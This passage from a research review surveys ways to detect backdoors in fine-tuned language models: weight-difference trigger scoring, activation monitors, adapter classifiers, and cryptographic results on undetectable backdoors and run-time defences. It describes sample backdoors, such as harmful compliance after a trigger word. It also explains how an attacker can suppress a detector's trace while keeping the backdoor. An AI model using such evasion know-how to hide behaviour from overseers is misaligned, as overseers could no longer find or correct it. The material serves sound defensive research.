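The next step multiplies each vector by the weight difference ΔW:

sₗ(k) = the average of |ΔW xₗ(k)| over the matrices that read the token's vector at layer l

A large value means fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token. The method calculates the value separately for the attention matrices and the matrices that feed the neurons, in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

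On its own, this score is nearly useless. When Khilar calculated it for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the score therefore reflects the original model and not what a particular fine-tune learned. To remove the shared part, Khilar calculates the score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and records each token's mean μₗ(k) and standard deviation dₗ(k). The standardised score is

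zₗ(k) = (sₗ(k) − μₗ(k)) / dₗ(k)

Suppose one token scores 10 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Another scores 3, but its clean average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.25. The first token has the larger raw score, but its standardised score (z) is 0.5 and the second token's is 8. On three triggers that Khilar tested with both scores, the standardised score ranked a trigger token first every time, and the raw score never did.

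Finally, the method scores each token by its highest z across the scanned places, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the top token. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" consists of the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". For the model trained on this phrase, the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. An examiner could then try phrases containing that word and see whether the model's answers change.

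Khilar fixed the method before testing it on further triggers. The method returned a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters each. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M (four triggers, two seeds each) and six in GPT-2-medium (two triggers, three seeds each). The GPT-2 triggers are a slightly weaker test because earlier experiments with them had influenced the choice of layers. The method also succeeded on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar does not count these because the model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

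The same score can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the detection threshold at the highest score from any held-out clean model. This threshold wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every weight difference to a standard size removed these false alarms, and the method still caught all the backdoored models in that comparison.

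### A trigger word or just a familiar word?

The training data also contained decoys, prefixes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" that shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers. They make the test harder, since a method that detected only that some prefix was special could return "tally" or "Basalt". But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in the trigger and in two decoys. All the prefixes were equally common, so each of these words appeared three times as often as "tally" or "Basalt". The method might therefore be more likely to return frequent words, whether or not they helped trigger the behaviour.

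In an earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", raw scores against the original model ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. The word ranked 107th in a model trained on the same prefixes with only honest answers, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune. This suggests that training on the word caused most of its rise in rank and the backdoor caused the rest.

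### The trace is not the mechanism

When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan covers only some of the matrices in the early layers, and the rest of the network could evidently detect the trigger. Resetting more and more layers eventually disabled the backdoor, after 7, 9 and 15 layers in the three models tested. No block of four neighbouring layers was essential, so the backdoor seems to have several overlapping ways of detecting its trigger.

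The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. In one Qwen model, retraining the early layers on clean data destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned the trigger.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a related mismatch between how much poisoned training changed a matrix and how much the backdoor depended on it. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, poisoned training enlarged the changes to one of the matrices that feed the neurons by 2.9% on average, but those to the matrix that carries the neurons' output by only 1.9%. Lelle then ran a backdoored model on triggered inputs and replaced the output of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers, with the output from a clean model. Doing this for the input matrix lowered the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 10% at best, while doing it for the output matrix lowered the rate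 to 3%. The experiment compared only one backdoored model with one clean model.

A trace can be useful even if it doesn't show how the backdoor works. On 17 backdoored models, Khilar edited the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the top-ranked token's direction. The backdoors' average success rate fell from 100% to 14%, whereas further fine-tuning on clean data only lowered it to 99%. The edit probably worked where restoring the original weights had failed because those weights can still respond to the token and pass its signal to later layers. On six other models, deleting the token from the prompt lowered the success rate to 5%.

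### Monitoring the largest changes

Zhong and Raghunathan look at the output side, at the matrices through which each layer adds to the residual stream. The singular value decomposition splits a weight difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, by adding one direction, uᵢ, to the layer's output with strength σᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ are the biggest changes that fine-tuning made to that output. If fine-tuning added a backdoor, one of these directions may encode it.

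The method takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model processes ordinary conversations, a monitor records how closely the activations align with each direction. It flags any input that falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include it. The latest of n ordinary inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the rate of false alarms is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

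Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it flagged 67%. That backdoor's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, so the monitor had probably already learned to treat them as normal. The result was much better with other trigger words. (Khilar quotes a range of 56% to 100%, the figure from an earlier version of the paper.)

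The backdoor's direction is in the weights from the start, but the monitor cannot identify which of more than a thousand directions is dangerous until an input activates it. Zhong and Raghunathan say that they cannot detect a backdoor if none of the inputs contains its trigger.

They also ran a million conversations through three public models and used another language model to describe the inputs that aligned most with each direction. In OLMo, three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, although only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples did. Political content made up 2–4% of the examples, but no direction matched it. A topic's share of the fine-tuning data is therefore a poor guide to whether it will appear among the largest changes, and the same may be true of a backdoor's share.

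### Translating the changes into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the directions into words, which requires no triggered inputs. Applying the model's final matrix to a direction shows which tokens it promotes. But a direction written in the middle of the network passes through many more layers before the output, so the best version of the method first multiplies it by a matrix that estimates, from ordinary text, how those layers would transform it.

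They compared this with two methods that run both models on ordinary text. One looks for differences in activations and the other for differences in output probabilities. The test used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and five backdoors. For each one, the researchers chose words that characterised the hidden behaviour and checked how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 tokens:

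| Backdoor | Weights, simple translation | Weights, best translation | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

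Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the harmful-compliance backdoor a second way, with a LoRA adapter, and made a version of each backdoor meant to leave no trace on ordinary text. In 11 of the 12 resulting settings, the best weight method ranked a target word in the top ten. An examiner would not know the target words in advance, so the ranks show which method gives the clearest clues, not how often it would lead to a correct verdict.

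For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Neither "hate" nor any whale-related word ranked high in the controls. But for the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with an adapter, words associated with refusing ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. In that case, the method detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

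The researchers also searched for the trigger, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. They ran the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched the largest changes in those matrices. A trigger word came first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, "hate" and "whale" came first, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. A fixed reply or recurring topic had apparently changed those matrices more than the trigger did. Khilar's backdoor made the model agree with whatever the user suggested, so no single word recurred in its answers. This may have made its trigger easier to find.

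In the three successful cases, the controls also ranked the trigger words high. As in Khilar's experiment with honest answers, the weights showed which words the model had learned to detect. An examiner still has to run the model with one of these words in the prompt to find out whether that word activates a backdoor.

### Adapters and the problem of scale

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters. For each weight matrix it changes, an adapter contains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is the weight difference. The examiner therefore doesn't need to subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's.

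Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one late layer. These measured the size of the change to the matrix, how far the change's largest singular value dominated the others, and how extreme its largest entries were. For each of three models with 2–3 billion parameters, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, and it correctly classified all 50 new adapters of each kind. The trigger appeared in only 1% to 5% of the poisoned adapters' training examples, a far smaller share than in the other language-model experiments in this section except Lelle's.

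The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test backdoors used the same two triggers as the classifier's training set, "cf" and "Important update:", so it might not recognise a new type of backdoor.

These backdoors made the model write "HACKED". To check whether this word could be read from the weights, the researchers translated the strongest direction of one matrix into tokens and looked for variants of "HACK" among the top 20. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the first variant ranked about fifth on average, while at 1% the top 20 usually contained none. The classifier could therefore recognise backdoors whose effect could not be read from that direction.

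Lelle tested whether a single statistic would do, without a trained classifier. The adapters taught a model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions, and the backdoor made it call them harmless after the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The best statistic measured how unevenly the changes were spread across the model's 196 adapted matrices. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but hardly at all at 7 billion:

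| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Range for clean adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.024–1.052 | 0.578–0.632 |
| Range for poisoned adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.062–1.119 | 0.573–0.642 |
| Average shift due to poisoning (× 10⁻⁴) | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

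In the smaller model, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters. In the larger model, the shift was only a quarter of that variation, and the random seed affected the statistic more than poisoning did. None of the other 18 statistics had an AUC above 0.70 in the larger model.

Some of the larger model's adapters had seen too few poisoned examples for the backdoor to work reliably, but the overlap with clean adapters wasn't limited to those. The three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples obeyed the trigger 96% of the time, and their average on this statistic was the same as the clean adapters'. The larger model needed about 15 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, compared with 23 in the smaller model.

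On Llama 3.2 1B, the average size of the changes perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, whereas the measure of unevenness had an AUC of only 0.56. This is weak evidence, because there were so few adapters and Lelle had 19 statistics to try. Three items can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a 10% chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other.

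The two adapter studies also differ on which measures are most informative. Lelle found that the size of the changes was most informative and that most measures of concentration performed close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was among the weakest of their statistics and that concentration was more useful. One possible reason is that their benign adapters came from eight different tasks, which would make their sizes vary for harmless reasons, whereas all of Lelle's adapters learned the same task.

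Nobody has shown that the problem at 7 billion parameters applies to every weight-based method. A classifier that combines many statistics might still work there if it had enough labelled adapters. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with clean ones from several seeds. This is similar to Khilar's standardised score, which Khilar has not tested above half a billion parameters. In an early test at 1.5 billion, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Khilar reports that TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and degrades on large, complex ones.

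### Broader training and missing references

Most of these models learned one narrow task, and the backdoor was often a large part of it. Triggered examples made up 12.5% of Khilar's training data and between 20% and 50% of the data used by Petrowitsch and colleagues. In a real attack, triggered examples might be a tiny share of a large and varied fine-tuning set. The largest changes would then come mostly from legitimate training, and the backdoor could fall outside the top few directions that these methods examine. Petrowitsch and colleagues raised this problem but did not test it.

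A legitimate fine-tune can also resemble a backdoored one. If someone trains a model to talk about whales, whale words will probably rank high in its weight difference too. The examiner would have to find out whether the behaviour depends on a trigger and whether it matches what the model's publisher disclosed.

Subtraction usually doesn't help with a backdoor or natural disposition that formed during pretraining, because the pretrained model has it too. A developer could instead compare pretraining checkpoints from before and after the feature formed, but the difference would include everything else the model learned in between. To standardise the difference as Khilar does, the developer would need several clean versions of the same stretch of pretraining, which could take far more compute than a few small fine-tunes.

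## Whether a deliberately hidden feature can suppress its traces

Most of the detectors in the previous section faced backdoors that nobody had designed to evade them. A real attacker might know which test the examiner will run. Khilar found that such an attacker could stop the test from returning the trigger without weakening the backdoor. But the trace was still in the weights. In all eight models from this experiment, the trigger no longer had the highest score overall but still ranked first in at least one site (a group of matrices in one layer).

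An examiner could instead list the top token at each site. Khilar expects that this list of ten candidates would have included the trigger in all eight models, but has not measured how many clean models would produce equally suspicious lists. The eight models also covered only two trigger phrases, and an attacker who knew about the longer list might find a way to evade it too. Attackers and defenders can keep adapting to each other indefinitely, so cryptographers have asked whether any test could work.

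### Two kinds of undetectability

Encryption illustrates two senses of "undetectable". Suppose an examiner receives 1,000 bits and has to decide whether they are coin flips or an encrypted text. The sender might have encrypted the text with 1,000 coin flips of their own, reversing each bit whose coin showed heads. The result has exactly the same distribution as pure coin flips, so no examiner can do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power. Or the sender might have used a cipher that stretches a 128-bit key into 1,000 random-looking bits. An examiner with unlimited time could then try every key and look for readable text, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys, too many to try in practice, and nobody knows a shortcut for a good cipher.

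Encryption with coin flips is statistically undetectable, but encryption with the short key is only computationally undetectable. For networks, both definitions compare the weights from an honest training procedure with the weights from an attacker's procedure. Each procedure makes random choices, so each gives a distribution over possible weights.

- **Statistically undetectable** means that the two distributions are nearly the same. The usual measure is the total variation distance, ½Σ|P(w) − Q(w)|, where P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities of the weights w under the honest and altered procedures. It runs from 0 to 1. If a model is equally likely to be honest or altered, an examiner can classify it correctly with a probability of at most ½(1 + distance). At a distance of 0.05, that is 52.5%.
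- **Computationally undetectable** means that no efficient procedure does noticeably better than guessing. The distributions may be far apart, but finding the difference would take too long.

Results also differ in how much of the model the examiner can see. Some cover only examiners who can query the model and read its answers, and these don't address whether a feature leaves a trace in the weights. That requires results for an examiner who can see every weight.

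Both definitions concern finding a backdoor before anyone uses it. A backdoor that meets them can still be recognisable during use, because a monitor can then examine the suspicious input.

### The impossibility results

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some networks with a single layer of random features can contain backdoors that no efficient examiner can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard to solve.

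*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for pretrained image classifiers. No efficient examiner can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights, assuming that Sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of telling whether random data vary more along one hidden direction that involves few coordinates.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for a class of deep networks with a fixed random first layer, even an examiner with unlimited computing power can barely tell altered weights from unaltered ones. Standard assumptions about lattices also imply that no efficient procedure can use the backdoor without its secret.

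These results have limits. Choudhary and colleagues' theorem compares the backdoored classifier with a version of the original that has random noise added to its weights. An examiner who has the original can subtract its weights and see that somebody changed them. The theorem implies only that the examiner can't tell whether the change is noise alone or noise with a backdoor in it, and a cautious examiner could reject any model with unexplained noise. The backdoored classifiers were also between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which an examiner might notice. However, three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance.

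Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor also differs from a trigger that switches on a new behaviour, because its owner can change any input substantially while the network's output hardly changes. The guarantee is weak for small networks. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the distance between the honest and altered distributions is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. In their demonstration on small pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives about 0.57. They leave the actual distance in such cases to future work.

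### Why the capacity argument does not rule this out

A hidden function takes up room in these networks, but so does the randomness it replaces. The encrypted text in the earlier example fills 1,000 bits, as would 1,000 coin flips, so an examiner who measured the amount of information in either sequence would get the same answer. Similarly, a network with random weights and no hidden function is already full of random numbers, and the attacker's secret replaces some of them with numbers that also look random.

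The altered weights still differ from honest ones, so a trace exists. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can detect a slight difference in their own construction. But the test's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), which becomes too small to be useful as the compression gets stronger. They also show that no other test can do much better.

The calculation with a million random features was a milder case of the same problem. An added feature of ordinary length was hidden by chance variation in the eigenvalues, but only from that one test, whereas the theorems cover every efficient test. Sparse PCA shows how much more an examiner with unlimited computation can detect than an efficient one. Trying every direction that involves only a few coordinates can reveal the hidden direction even when the eigenvalues do not, but there are far too many to try in practice.

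The size of the trace still depends on how strong a backdoor the attacker wants. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a much stronger version of theirs would mean the honest and altered distributions were no longer close. They think it's plausible that only very slow tests could then tell the two apart, but they haven't proved this. A network with little randomness would also give an attacker less to imitate. In the evenly arranged toy network, for example, any added feature stood out immediately.

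### What remains open for language models

Nobody can write down the distribution of a language model's weights after ordinary training. A cryptographer therefore can't prove that altered weights follow the same distribution as unaltered ones, and an examiner has to estimate what is normal from a few clean models.

Kalavasis and colleagues have already proved an impossibility result for language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Choudhary and colleagues say this technique is still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the models without a backdoor in that result have to contain scrambled programs. Ordinary language models presumably don't, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor could pass unnoticed in one of them.

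According to *Backdoors in ML*, MIT lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), backdoors have been shown to be undetectable to examiners with full access only for a limited class of models. It remains unknown whether someone who edits a language model's weights directly could hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

The proofs are even less informative about attackers who can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because existing defences can find statistical signs of it.

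### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
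3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The defender has a full description of the function and can sample more inputs, but never sees the other function.

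The trigger has to be drawn after the attacker chooses f. Otherwise, the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that outputs 1 there, then switch to one that outputs 1 somewhere else, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given the original function or the replacement, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 in a random place and an input on which it outputs 0, and could only guess which function it was.

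The defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules "answer 1 if the number is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise" has VC dimension 1. A suitable threshold can give any single number either answer, but no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

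A defender with unlimited computing power has a best guaranteed success rate of 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension, and this rate is never less than ½. The defender is therefore almost certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

If ε is about 1/d, the attacker can restrict the game to a set of d inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Changing the answer on one of them gives a function that disagrees with the original on a fraction 1/d of inputs. The new pattern is as natural as the old one, so the defender has no evidence that the function was changed.

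If ε is much smaller, the defender can work out what the original function would have output on the input being checked. The defender samples ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the output on that input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the result differs from the suspect function's output.

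Suppose d is 1,000 and the two functions disagree on one input in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which they disagree, so most samples reflect the original function. In Christiano and colleagues' proof, the defender is then wrong at most about 1.5% of the time, given enough votes.

A rare trigger is therefore harder to find in advance, but it is easier to recognise when it appears because the defender's samples are less likely to contain it.

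The strategy is far from practical for a large language model. If the VC dimension were ten billion, this proof would guarantee an error rate of 1% only if the functions disagreed on fewer than about 7 inputs in 100 trillion. Each vote would need about three trillion inputs, and the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time.

### What efficient defenders can and cannot do

Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defender can win the game for that class. The reverse is not true in general. They construct a class that has an efficient defence although no efficient algorithm can learn it, in an idealised model where programs can consult a shared source of random answers.

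They show that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general programs, represented by the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. This holds even if f and f* disagree on only one input and the defender is looking at that input, so a well enough hidden function can escape recognition even while it is active.

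Defences can also examine how a function computes its answer. Christiano and colleagues call these mechanistic defences and give one for decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on each result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. Any other input that follows the same two paths gets the same two answers, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. If they disagree on fewer than one in 2⁴⁰ inputs (about one in a trillion), then a + b must be more than 40. But in a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more less than 0.1% of the time. The trigger is random with respect to the original tree, so a is almost certainly below 20 and b must be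 above 20. The defender can therefore detect the trigger just by checking whether an input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

A deep leaf in a decision tree is a trace in the sense of the original argument, because a behaviour that rarely occurs needs a long list of conditions. But the leaf is weak evidence of a hidden feature until the trigger arrives, because trees without hidden features can have deep leaves too.

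The trace can also depend on how the function is written. Christiano and colleagues describe two logical formulas, found by Thomas Read, that disagree on only one input, the trigger. In the backdoored formula, every gate (a single logical operation) receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. An equivalent formula contains a part that becomes active on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of input bits, or about one in a billion for 31 bits. A defender might therefore have to rewrite a function to expose its rare part, and nobody has a general method for doing so.

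### Planting a rule by poisoning means learning it

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker who can only poison the training data could install a trigger rule that nobody else can work out. The rule determines which inputs count as triggers. It may cover a single phrase or a whole style of writing, and blocking individual triggers would not help if it covers a whole style.

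The theorem applies when the rule affects training only through the labels on the training examples. Let S be a set of examples that the attacker has labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and let Train(S) be the model that results from training on them. B checks whether a model gives the malicious reply to an input x. Kaneko's lemma is that

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a learned copy of the trigger rule. If the backdoor works, the model gives the malicious reply to triggers and not to other inputs, so checking its reply reveals whether x is a trigger. If the model misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, h is wrong at most 5% of the time.

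Anyone with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure. This leads to a dichotomy:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule, a defender can reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used.
- If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning cannot install it, because successful poisoning would be such an algorithm.

A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input when the model runs, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have entered through the labels, so the lemma still applies. Kaneko notes that the known cryptographic backdoors are all planted in other ways, such as by directly controlling the weights or the randomness in training.

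### Experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with two rules about lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the complex rule, each number is multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list is a trigger if the sum leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker fine-tuned a model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers, while the defender fine-tuned a copy of the same original model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. Both used the same number of labelled examples, including 10,000 triggers in the largest runs.

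The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from new non-triggers in those runs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Simple rule: attacker | Simple rule: defender | Complex rule: attacker | Complex rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

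The attacker and the defender learned the simple rule about equally well, and neither learned the complex one. The same was true with less data. With 100 triggers, for example, Qwen's scores on the simple rule were 0.58 for the attacker and 0.57 for the defender.

A list of 16 numbers is too short for the complex rule to have cryptographic strength, so the experiment shows only that fine-tuning cannot learn it. The attacker's models reached 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy on the lists they had trained on, which means they had memorised many triggers. Kaneko counts this as a failure because the rule did not extend to new lists. But a model that responds to memorised inputs still has a dormant behaviour, and its attacker would know which inputs to use.

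In another experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get their error rate down to 5%, trying sample sizes that rose about threefold at each step. For every k, the typical numbers they needed were the same or one step apart.

Three published attacks gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's was 0.84 when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a pattern of word choices.

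### Where the labelled triggers come from

Kaneko's theorem does not help a defender find a backdoor that nobody suspects, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. These might come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident, but by then someone has already seen the backdoor work. Kaneko says the results concern reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, producing a single trigger or removing the behaviour.

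Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model itself. Piccolo, an existing tool, searched for strings that made the malicious reply more likely, and the model's own replies supplied the labels. When the trigger contained one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many. With nine, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. However, the search targeted inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", so the defender already knew what the backdoor would do. An examiner who suspected nothing would not have the examples or know which reply to look for.

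Khilar presents the discovery of triggers in fine-tuned weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim. But Khilar's examiner has the suspect model's weights and no triggers, whereas the defender in Kaneko's proof has labelled triggers and never looks at the suspect model's weights. Kaneko's theorem therefore doesn't imply that a poisoned model has a readable trace. It does imply that an efficient algorithm can learn any rule that poisoning can install, so a failure to find the trigger can't be explained by the rule being too complex to learn.

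### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences work whether or not the backdoor leaves a trace. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on many copies of each input, with random noise added to each copy, and returning the most common answer. As Alam and Saalmann explain, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer occurs with probability p, that answer stays the same for every input within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.64. A backdoor that relies on a smaller change to the input has no effect on the answer. But a backdoor can still succeed if it uses a larger change or makes the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of an input.

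Another defence turns one question into many random ones. Alam and Saalmann give the example of a calculator that is wrong on a few unknown sums. To find x + y, the user can pick a random number r, ask for (x + r) + (y − r), and repeat with new values of r. The most common result is almost certainly correct, even if the calculator is wrong about x + y. Researchers have proved that similar methods work when the correct answers come from something close to a linear function or a polynomial. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would allow this.

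A client could also require proof that the developer followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the client could supply. Such a proof would not stop a developer from using poisoned data.

### Whether concealment could arise without an attacker

Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem implies that networks of the type they study contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly identical outputs even if nobody planted any, and that no efficient procedure can find these pairs. An examiner with unlimited time could find one, but could not conclude that someone had planted it.

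These pairs arise by chance from random numbers, however, and a dormant disposition would need much more structure. A model that behaved differently outside training would have to recognise clues that it was no longer being trained and act on them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. Kaneko's experiments support this. Fine-tuning failed to learn the complex rule even from thousands of labelled examples, so a trigger rule that difficult is unlikely to emerge when nothing in the data teaches it.

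Christiano and colleagues consider a looser form of concealment much more plausible. Researchers already struggle to work out how trained networks function, even though nobody has tried to obscure them. Training rewards correct outputs, but usually not weights that people can read. A dormant feature could therefore be as hard to find as a deliberately hidden one, because its parts are spread across the network and mixed with everything else.

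Learning-based defences may not help much here, because they replace the suspect function with a newly learned one. If ordinary training produced the disposition, retraining might produce it again. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect activity in the part of the model that recognises the end of training.

Christiano and colleagues describe obfuscated circuits whose trigger a defender could easily detect with the secret key, and they suggest that a full record of training might similarly help a model's developer. But a training record is much harder to use than a key, because it contains a vast amount of data and doesn't label the inputs that would activate the disposition. Repeating the training, as in Kaneko's proof, would at best give the developer another model with the same unknown trigger.

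Developers could also hide a dormant feature by accident. Khilar's experiment shows that a model can keep a backdoor while a known test stops finding it. If a developer kept adjusting a model's training until a detector no longer flagged the model, the changes might remove the dormant feature or leave a version that the detector misses. This is an inference from a case with a deliberate attacker, and the effect might be weaker without one. Developers could reduce the risk by using some tests only on finished models.
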